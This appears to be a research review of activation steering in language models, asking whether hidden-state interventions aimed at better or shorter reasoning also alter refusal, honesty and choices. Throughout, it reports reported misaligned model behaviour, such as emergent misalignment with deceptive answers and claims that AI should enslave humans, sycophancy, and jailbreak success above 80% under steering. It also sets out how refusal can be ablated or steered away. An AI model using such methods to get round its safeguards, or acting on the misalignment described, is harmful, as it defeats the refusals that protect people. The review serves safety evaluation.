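# Do Interventions on a Language Model's Hidden States Change Its Values or Only Its Competence?

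## Interventions on hidden states, and what would count as a change of values

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers mostly change a model's behavior by training it further or rewording its instructions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes partway through a run without changing its parameters, the numbers set by training. Some of these interventions aim to make a model more truthful or less flattering, while others aim only at better or shorter reasoning. Because the altered numbers also encode much else, an intervention meant to help with arithmetic could change which requests the model refuses, how honest it is, or which options it chooses. Nobody has settled how often this happens or when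 it would count as a change in values. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, because steering requires access to a model's inner workings, which outsiders seldom have for the largest commercial systems.

### From layer to layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer updates it using weights, which are parameters that stay fixed after training. A hidden state, or activation, is the list for one token at one layer.

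A layer does not replace the list. It computes another list of the same length and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: the sum does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another by adding to it and taking their input from it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out what one layer does to an activation x, leaving aside some housekeeping:

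x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn, the attention step, brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it. MLP, the multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

The residual stream holds a few hundred numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds to the stream, and its addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it, which makes steering possible. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 15, every later layer receives the vector as part of its input, and the model's weights don't change.

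### Steering vectors, addition and ablation

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the difference between two points is an arrow, with a direction and a length. Steering relies on the observation that many traits correspond, at least roughly, to such directions. The usual way to find one is difference in means, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) states compactly. Collect a set B of prompts that show the wanted behaviour and a set A that show the unwanted one. Run the model on both, record the activations at one chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

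v = mean(B) − mean(A)

The result, v, is the steering vector. In a common variant, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the prompts come in pairs. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) used two copies of each multiple-choice question that differed only in the final answer letter, so that the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the trait. For reasoning, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the contrast can use activations from passages labelled for a particular reasoning behaviour.

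Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The prompts in B give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). The prompts in A give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The steering vector is then (3, 4), and its length is 5.

Addition puts a multiple of this vector into the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the intervention, h' is the activation after it, and α is the steering strength. If h = (2, 1) and α = 0.5, then h' = (3.5, 3). A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction, towards the behaviour in A.

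Ablation takes out of the activation whatever part of it lies along v. For this the vector must have length 1, so (3, 4) shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The formula is

h' = h − (v·h)v

where v·h, the dot product, is the sum of the entries multiplied pair by pair. For the same h it comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which gives h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of that result with v is zero, so later layers find nothing along that direction.

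The two operations differ in how they affect an unrelated prompt whose activation, (4, −3), has no component along v. Ablation leaves the activation unchanged, while addition at strength 0.5 moves it to (5.5, −1), the same shift it gives every other activation. Capping, a gentler operation, changes an activation only when its component along a direction passes a set limit. The vector used in addition can be large. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) set the strength as a multiple of the average length of the activations at the chosen layer and tried multiples from 0.25 to 2. At a multiple of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation.

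Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. When they added this direction to Gemma 7B's activations during a request for three benefits of yoga, the model generated a refusal stating that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Two measures come up constantly in this research, cosine similarity and KL divergence. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the original and steered models give the next token. It is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the original model splits evenly between two possible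 next words and the steered model splits about 71 to 29, the divergence is about 0.1. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) used 0.1 as the limit in its standard setting, discarding any choice of layer and strength whose average divergence on ordinary harmless instructions was higher.

### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt also changes activations, but it does so by adding tokens, which the model processes as usual and which take up room in its input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, changing the weights and therefore affecting every answer until someone restores the old weights. Steering needs no extra text or new weights, and the operator can switch it off between requests or adjust its strength with α. The effect of adjusting α is less predictable than the formula suggests, because it also depends on the activation to which the vector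 is added and on how later layers process the sum.

Steering is also more similar to fine-tuning than it looks. Arditi and colleagues show that ablating a direction at every layer gives the same result as a single edit to the weights that stops the model from ever writing in that direction. The alternatives to steering have side effects too. Siu and colleagues point to earlier findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can weaken a model's safety, and that training on human ratings can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear.

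### Competence and values

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capabilities, from what it tends to do, its propensities. Here, "values" means a model's steady propensities in what it refuses, asserts and chooses. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. More of a capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises with it. A propensity can do harm by excess as well as by deficiency. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one for the $10, and only a moderate attitude to risk picks the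 best option. If θ is the level of the propensity and the acceptable band runs from b₁ to b₂, the chance of success is proportional to

σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharp the edges of the band are. Remove the upper limit and the second factor becomes 1. What remains is the standard formula for a capability.

Researchers measure competence as accuracy on tasks, such as the school-level and expert-level multiple-choice questions that Siu and colleagues used. They have to infer values from several kinds of test. For refusal, they measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it turns down. To test honesty, Siu and colleagues had models choose between a true statement and a plausible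 falsehood, and also checked whether a model that rephrases a user's opinion alters it without saying so. Their tests of choices included short moral dilemmas. These tests don't cleanly separate values from competence, because a model that picks the falsehood may be dishonest or may not know which statement is true. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests of propensities often also measure capability or the refusal mechanism.

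### Three explanations of a side effect

Suppose a team steers a model towards shorter reasoning and then finds that it complies with more harmful requests. The cause could be general damage, a shifted refusal threshold or value drift, and the team would expect to find different things in each case.

A side effect is general damage if any disturbance of the same size would have caused it. A random vector of equal length should then produce much the same effect, and other behaviours should suffer too. Korznikov and colleagues found considerable damage of this kind when they steered models with 1,000 random vectors on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models had refused. Averaged over requests and vectors, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Across models and prompts, compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Gibberish counted as safe, so these figures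 include only usable harmful answers. At the strength used for Llama, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%. General damage can therefore make a model refuse less often while barely changing its score on a standard competence test, so a random vector is a much better check for such damage than the test score.

A vector's intended effect seems to depend on its direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared CAA vectors at 109 settings with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. The CAA vectors shifted answers as intended by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. So a vector could well produce its intended effect because of its direction but weaken refusal only because of its length. Length does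 affect the output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early study of the older model GPT-2-XL, a random vector as long as the paper's "anger" vector made no visible difference to the text, but one ten times as long did.

If an intervention only moves the refusal threshold, the model refuses more or less readily than before and is otherwise the same. When the threshold is loosened, the attack success rate should rise, the false refusal rate should fall, and honesty and moral choices should stay the same wherever there is nothing to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives reason to think that this happens, because it reports one direction for refusal and a distinct one for harmfulness. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended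 to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. The yoga answer may therefore be only a refusal with a reason attached, rather than a new opinion about yoga.

Value drift is a consistent shift in refusal, honesty and choices that a random vector of the same size does not reproduce. It should appear even when nobody asks for anything harmful. The clearest known example comes from fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then behaved badly in areas far from coding. *Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier report of that work, describes models that gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. It reports that they behaved differently from models that had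 only lost their inclination to refuse.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then steering it towards honesty with a vector taken from the original model. Fine-tuning lowered the model's mean alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2 and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the honesty score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both well above the original 56.3%, but raised mean alignment only to about 61. The two scores fell and rose together but by very different amounts, which is some reason to doubt that a model's values depend on a single direction.

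Steering itself might cause such drift. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of the ordinary model Qwen3.5-27B from those of a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, using identical prompts, and added the resulting vector to the ordinary model. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, where the rate had been close to zero. This could be value drift, but both main benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which a model with a lower refusal threshold would also answer across all categories. Distinguishing the two explanations would require questions that give the model nothing to refuse. Both could also be true, since a long vector in an unlucky direction may do general damage and shift the threshold as well.

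### Conduct is all that a test records

All these tests record what a model writes, which can be a misleading guide to what it values. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered models on questions about social norms, with the answers "taboo", "normal" and "expected" labelled A, B and C. The vectors appeared to shift the models' judgement of norms. The researchers then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. In one reassignment, the vectors still pushed the models towards the old letters, by 3.00 on the paper's scale compared with 4.63 before, while the push towards the intended meaning became slightly negative (−0.33). Much of what looked like a change in moral outlook was therefore a preference for certain letters, which the original test alone would not have revealed. The letters had a stronger effect than the meaning in all five reassignments,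 though the meaning had the stronger effect on another set of moral questions.

Another difficulty would remain even with perfect tests, because some traits, such as updating on evidence, belong to both competence and values. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models switch to an answer suggested by a user or by a trustworthy source. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus look like the more principled model. But Opus also followed the trustworthy source less often, 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet, and these figures include cases in which the source was right and the model had been wrong.

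The link also held within a single model. Shapira and colleagues took 1,000 weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, a tiny fraction of the total, and set them to zero. The model became less sycophantic, but it also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Broad damage is an unlikely explanation, because performance on general tasks and the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt hardly changed. This was an edit to weights rather than hidden states, but milder interventions in the same study, including steering, also reduced both sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections.

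It is unclear whether such a model has lost competence or changed its values. It is less accurate when a tool gives it the right result, but it has also gone from deferring too much to deferring too little, which is a change in what it tends to do. Shapira and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a drop in sycophancy to also report how often the model still changes its answer when it should.

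## Interventions that aim to improve reasoning

Making a model check its work less often or express less doubt changes what it tends to do, even if its developers only wanted shorter or more accurate answers. Most research on steering such habits uses reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from 2025. Its developer also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to reason in the same way. Most of the experiments below use these distilled models or the similarly small Qwen3 models.

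### Backtracking and expressed doubt

Reasoning models often abandon one approach for another, which researchers call backtracking, and comment on their own uncertainty. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) increased and decreased both behaviors in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They gave distilled models 500 tasks, from formal logic to creative problems, and had GPT-4o label each passage in the chains of thought by its function. One riddle asks what has cities but no houses and forests but no trees (a map). In the reasoning about this riddle, a sentence that begins "Wait, perhaps" counts as backtracking because the model drops one reading for another, and "That might be a stretch, though" counts as uncertainty.

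To get the backtracking vector, the researchers averaged the activations over the backtracking passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They scaled the result to the length of the average activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how much the vector at each layer would change the next-token probabilities, leaving out early layers where the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens. They chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

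Venhoff and colleagues tested vectors for reasoning behaviours on 50 new tasks. Adding a behaviour's vector to the model's hidden states raised the share of text that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. Venhoff and colleagues did not report whether the answers got better or worse, so the results show control over reasoning but don't establish a gain in competence.

The uncertainty vector is also related to honesty. A model steered away from uncertainty expresses doubt less often, and if its accuracy does not improve, it has become overconfident. Testing for this would require comparing the doubt the model expresses with the errors it makes, which this study did not do.

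### Shorter chains of thought

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive to generate, and much of the text repeats earlier work. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) built a vector to shorten them. For each of 50 maths questions, they collected the model's own wordy chain of thought and a terse solution from GPT-4o, written mostly in formulas. They ran the model on every question with each solution attached, recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average activation for the wordy solutions from the average for the terse ones. During generation they added the vector at every token, at layer 21 of two distilled models and layer 57 of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

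GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH500 of harder ones. The vector shortened the reasoning on both with almost no change in accuracy:

| Model | Test | Tokens, before and after | Reduction | Accuracy (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 61% | 88.8 → 89.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,080 → 536 | 50% | 88.6 → 88.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 34% | 89.2 → 89.2 |
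| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 2,610 → 850 | 67% | 89.1 → 89.3 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 51% | 93.8 → 94.2 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 1,530 → 830 | 46% | 96.5 → 96.4 |

The 67% that the paper highlights is the best result of these six cases. A vector from one test also worked on the other, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92, so brevity seems to have much the same direction in both kinds of problem. But the terse solutions came from a different model, GPT-4o, and lacked the second-guessing of the originals, so the vector probably also carries some of GPT-4o's style and a tendency not to double-check.

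Azizi and colleagues set the steering strength, which they write as γ, by limiting the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions. Steering changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. For a vector of length 1 and a small γ, the scores move by about γa, where a measures how strongly they respond to a small step along the vector. The response is not perfectly proportional, and a number L limits how quickly it can change along the way. The total movement is then at most γa + ½Lγ², and the KL divergence cannot exceed a quarter of its square:

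KL ≤ ¼(γa + ½Lγ²)²

The researchers wanted the largest strength γ that keeps the divergence within 0.001. If the response were exactly proportional, L would be 0 and the largest strength would be 2√0.001/a, or about 0.32 when a is 0.2. The strengths they used ranged from 0.275 to 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rule gave 0.275, close to the point where accuracy on MATH500 began to fall. Accuracy was clearly worse at 0.5.

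A limit of 0.001 is a weaker guarantee than it looks, even though it is a hundredth of the 0.1 that Siu and colleagues allowed. The value of a is the median over 50 activations, so up to half of them respond more strongly than the formula assumes. The limit also applies to each token separately, and divergences add up over a text. At 0.001 per token, the 3,554 tokens of an average unsteered Llama solution on MATH500 allow a total of about 3.6. Finally, the 50 activations came from maths problems, so the rule would not prevent the same vector from moving the scores further on a harmful request.

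A more recent method shows that shortening reasoning can hurt performance on harder problems. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild an activation from a description. Vitenko took one correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B and found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph opened with a word such as "Wait" or "But". In the description for each break, he replaced the prediction of what came next with a prediction that the derivation would simply continue. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and unedited descriptions. VERS scales this vector to the same length as the activation and adds it only at paragraph breaks within the chain of thought, starting at the 256th token.

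Using the vector to suppress the model's checks saved 45.8% of tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On MATH-500 it saved 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points, and on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Many of the suppressed checks are superfluous. In 1,000 other solutions, the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of its doubting paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check did not change the answer. But some checks do find errors, including one in the solution that supplied the vector, which revealed that the model had an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. Vitenko could predict fairly well which checks would turn a wrong answer into a right one, but his two attempts to preserve those checks did not improve the balance between accuracy and length.

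The vector also had an unintended effect. At full strength on hard problems, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. This shows that a vector built to remove doubt can alter unrelated behavior, though a language switch isn't a change of values.

### Reasoning length set in advance

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the length of a model's reasoning can be predicted from its activations before the reasoning begins. They recorded the activation at the end of each maths question and fitted a linear formula to predict the number of reasoning tokens. Predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

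The MATH dataset grades its questions by difficulty from 1 to 5. To build the steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activation on level 1 questions from the average on each higher level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and grew longer with difficulty. The researchers averaged them and added the result at every layer and token, with strengths from −0.2 to 0.2.

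Positive strengths generally lengthened the reasoning and could improve accuracy. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose from 61.25% to 67.08%. With eight attempts per problem, that is 14 more correct attempts out of 240. Averaged over three maths tests, the gains ranged from 0.46 to 2.35 points.

Negative strengths shortened the reasoning, which did little harm on easy questions. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a strength of −0.2 cut R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning from about 5,900 tokens to 266 and its accuracy from 55.76% to 17.38%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Any change in refusal at that strength would be hard to distinguish from general damage.

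Much of the effect comes through the marker that ends the chain of thought. Steering in the negative direction raises the marker's score, so the model stops reasoning sooner. But raising the score directly has a different result. When Sheng and colleagues doubled it in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy dropped from 92.18% to 56.20%. The model had apparently moved its reasoning into the answer. The steering vector left the answer's length largely unchanged, so it must alter more than when the model stops reasoning. This makes it better for controlling length, but its other effects are harder to foresee. It moves the activations of any prompt towards those of a hard maths question, and nobody has reported how this affects the model's response to a request it ought to refuse.

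### Neurons that separate right answers from wrong ones

The methods so far change how a model reasons, which may or may not lead it to the right answer. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead used correctness to choose which neurons to change. They sampled several solutions to the same problem and paired right ones with wrong ones. Each neuron in the model's multilayer perceptrons computes a single number, which they averaged over each solution. They kept neurons whose average was positive in right solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse, and chose the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total. Their method, AdaRAS, pushes these neurons towards the values typical of right solutions.

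AdaRAS adds a fixed constant to each of 50 neurons at every generated token. Because the step from neurons to residual stream is linear, this is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the stream at each affected layer. That vector can overlap with a refusal direction, as any other vector can.

In early experiments, steering corrected some wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the model's prompt activations to predict whether the model would fail without steering, and steered only when the classifier predicted failure. On AIME problems, the classifier scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

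With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose by 13.04 points on AIME 2024 and 13.64 on AIME 2025, but each gain amounts to only three problems. The researchers had set some problems aside to find the neurons, which left 23 and 22 for testing. The unsteered model solved 11 and 9 of them. Steering every problem raised this to 13 and 10, and steering with the gate raised it to 14 and 12, so the gate added one problem on one test and two on the other. When the researchers added the gate to a simpler steering method, the model solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025. The evidence for the neurons themselves is somewhat better. Steering randomly chosen neurons lowered the scores to 8 and 6, and on a larger set of 150 older AIME problems, the full method raised the number of correct answers from 71 to 79.

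This gate protects correct answers, but it can't be relied on to protect refusals. The classifier was trained on maths and coding problems, where every answer is right or wrong. A request for help with a crime has no correct solution in that sense, so it is unknown whether the gate would open for it.

### Steering that depends on the state of the reasoning

A single vector may suit some moments in a chain of thought and not others. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that chooses among many vectors as the model reasons. The method is meant for cases where a model attempts a problem several times and another program picks the best attempt. Picking the best attempt helps little if they all contain the same mistake.

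The researchers ran the model on 200 maths problems and selected the 20% of paragraph breaks where it was least certain which token came next. At each break they had the model write 32 possible next steps, and another language model judged which made progress. They averaged the activations over each step, then subtracted the average of the unproductive steps from each productive one to get a set of directions for that break. They grouped similar breaks, and within each group they clustered the directions into a few steering vectors of length 1.

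On a new problem, the method intervenes only at paragraph breaks where the model is uncertain. It finds the group whose activations are closest to the model's current ones and picks one of that group's vectors at random, so that different attempts proceed differently. It adds the vector throughout the next step, with a strength between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's uncertainty.

Qwen3-4B solved 86.67% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in four attempts, up from 76.67%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Its average success rate on a single attempt rose from 70.83% to 76.67%. Qwen3-14B's average on six maths tests rose from 78.57% to 84.38% over four attempts. Choosing the vector to suit the current state mattered more than any other part of the design.

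Vitenko measured activations in Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues steered, and found an average length of about 900 at roughly the depth where their method works best. A vector of length 1 or less would change such an activation by about a thousandth, whereas the VERS vector is as long as the activation. If the published formula is complete, the state-dependent method is unlikely to cause general damage, but it is surprising that such a small change helps so much. The code may rescale the vector in a way the formula omits.

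### Missing tests of refusal, honesty and preferences

None of the six papers benchmarks refusal, honesty or preferences. Venhoff and colleagues counted kinds of passages, and Azizi and colleagues measured accuracy, length and speed. Vitenko tested only mathematics, Dong and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, and Zhang and colleagues tested both of those plus science and commonsense questions. Sheng and colleagues tested the broadest range, including general knowledge. One of their examples concerns morality, asking whether Kant's ethics forbids selling a tooth or engaging in prostitution. QwQ-32B chose "both" with and without steering, but the question tests knowledge of Kant, and a model could answer it correctly without holding Kant's view.

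High accuracy can't replace these tests. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors weakened refusal with hardly any loss on MMLU, and a reasoning vector that leaves MATH500 scores intact could also weaken refusal. Their experiments don't show that it would, since strength, layer and timing all differ. For example, VERS uses a vector with the same norm as the activation, which is within the range they tested. But it adds the vector only at paragraph breaks, after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so it would not affect a refusal in the first sentence of the chain of thought.

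The most direct evidence that reasoning vectors affect safety comes from *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, steering vectors made from harmless data eroded the models' safeguards and made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. Attack success rates rose to over 80% on standard benchmarks. The February version of the abstract covers steering for compliance and instruction-following, and the later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

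That is a serious result, but the 80% figure can't be attributed to the reasoning vectors, because the abstract gives one figure for the whole set. The set also includes vectors meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which are the most likely to weaken refusal of harmful ones and may account for the highest rates. The abstract also doesn't report how often the jailbreaks succeeded without steering. Steering would have added little if a jailbreak already succeeded 70% of the time, but would have accounted for most of the successes if that rate was 10%.

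The abstract also doesn't mention a comparison with random vectors of equal length, so general damage to the models could explain the weaker refusal. Another possible cause is a shift in the refusal threshold. If the truthfulness vectors made the models more truthful as well as easier to jailbreak, that would be some evidence for such a shift and against the models' values having got worse across the board. The reasoning vectors provide no similar evidence, because a gain in reasoning isn't evidence about honesty. They might also affect refusal by changing the length or content of the reasoning, even without any overlap between vectors. The results suggest that some vectors meant to improve reasoning also weaken refusal, though the abstract doesn't state by how much. It is unclear whether they change anything else that could count as a value.

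### Reusing a result on another model

Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* gives developers a reason to be cautious about testing a vector for side effects on one model and relying on the result for its close relatives. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Their test has 470 questions that invite well-known errors of judgement, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test result. The lure rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the tempting wrong answer.

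A linear classifier could read the distinction between biased and unbiased cases from the activations of both models, but steering along the corresponding direction had a clear effect only in the ordinary Llama model. On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable, that model's lure rate rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5. In the distilled model, the same procedure at four different layers produced only small, irregular changes, within a range of 5 points at the one layer for which the abstract gives a figure.

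Liu and Sreedhar claim only that this kind of steering can fail to carry over. They used a fixed vector at a fixed scale, and in one follow-up check it hardly changed the distilled model's next-token probabilities on the prompt, which suggests that the steering may have been too weak. A strength suited to the distilled model, or steering at several layers, might have worked. Sheng and colleagues found a similar difference in sensitivity. They steered their Qwen models at strengths up to 0.2 but used a tenth of that for R1-Distill-Llama-8B because it reacted more strongly.

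Safety tests therefore need to account for the fact that adding a vector at the same strength can have different effects in two models. Suppose a team adds a reasoning vector to a distilled model and finds that refusal hasn't changed. If reasoning hasn't changed either, the test shows only that the vector leaves refusal intact when it is ineffective. The same vector could still weaken refusal in a sibling model where it works, or in the first model at a higher strength that makes it effective. The team could also make the opposite error and assume that a vector that damages refusal in the ordinary Llama model will do the same in the distilled one, where it may do nothing. The team would at least have to check that the vector has its intended effect in both models, and compare refusal at strengths where that effect is about equally large.

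An intervention can transfer its intended effect to other models and still have side effects. Vitenko carried his vector from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters, by fitting a linear map between the activations of each pair of models and tuning the strength for each. The vector cut token use by 30% to 35% on 400 MATH questions at all four sizes he tried, but it also lowered accuracy on competition problems at every size. That loss was easy to notice because he was already measuring accuracy. A loss of refusal could have transferred too, and a test of maths problems would not have detected it.

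## How changed reasoning changes refusal and conduct

A reasoning model's final answer depends on both the prompt and the chain of thought, as *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) sets out. An intervention that changes the reasoning text can therefore change whether the model refuses, even if its vector has nothing in common with a refusal direction. In symbols,

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(refuse | x, r)

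where x is the request, r is a chain of thought, and the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Steering can act on the second factor, so that the model answers differently after the same text, or on the first, so that it writes different text.

Suppose a model mentions the harm in some request in 90% of its chains of thought, and refuses after 98% of those chains but only 20% of the others. It then refuses about 90% of the time. If a vector for brevity reduces the share of chains that mention the harm to 60%, refusal falls to about 67%, even though the model still responds to any given chain exactly as before.

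### Swapping the reasoning text

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, came close to measuring the two factors separately. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, steered the model away from refusal, and varied what happened to its chain of thought. Four of their conditions fit in a small table, which gives the share of requests the model then answered:

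| | No steering during the answer | Steering during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 0% | 39% |
| Reasoning written under steering | 48% | 94% |

The changed reasoning text alone reversed 48 refusals with steering turned off. Steering only the answer reversed 39. Together they reversed 94, close to the 87 expected from adding the separate effects.

In another condition, the researchers deleted the reasoning and steered the answer, which reversed 70 refusals instead of 39. The original reasoning must therefore have supported refusal. Yang and colleagues also argue that it actively counteracts the steering. This is harder to establish because they do not report how often the unsteered model complies without its reasoning.

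The vector in this experiment was the refusal direction itself, so the steered reasoning predictably favoured compliance. The ethical objections had disappeared from the examples the researchers inspected. A vector for brevity or confidence would produce different text, and nobody has run the same swap with one. The study also covers only one model, and its refusal classifier matched human labels on only 86% of 50 sampled responses, though that error rate could hardly produce gaps as wide as those in the table.

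Small differences in wording can change the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They sampled five chains of thought for each request and five answers after each chain, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among answers that shared only a request. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the scores of answers that shared a chain had an average standard deviation of 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the outcome.

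On a request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score over 15 runs was 0.98 when its reasoning opened with an attempt to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The same openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. Yamaguchi and colleagues had chosen requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning, so most requests will be less sensitive. Still, the brevity vector of Azizi and colleagues acts on every generated token, including those in the first sentence, and terse mathematical prose has little room for a remark about who is asking.

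### How much the model has settled beforehand

If refusal is already settled when the model starts to write, the text can carry only a small part of an intervention's effect. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that refusal is mostly settled by then. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. On harmful and harmless prompts in four models, the classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where chance is 0.5. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations seldom led to different outcomes. Turning the reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

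Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains switched at least once between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying. Most of these switches (between 71% and 92%) made no statistically significant difference to the answer.

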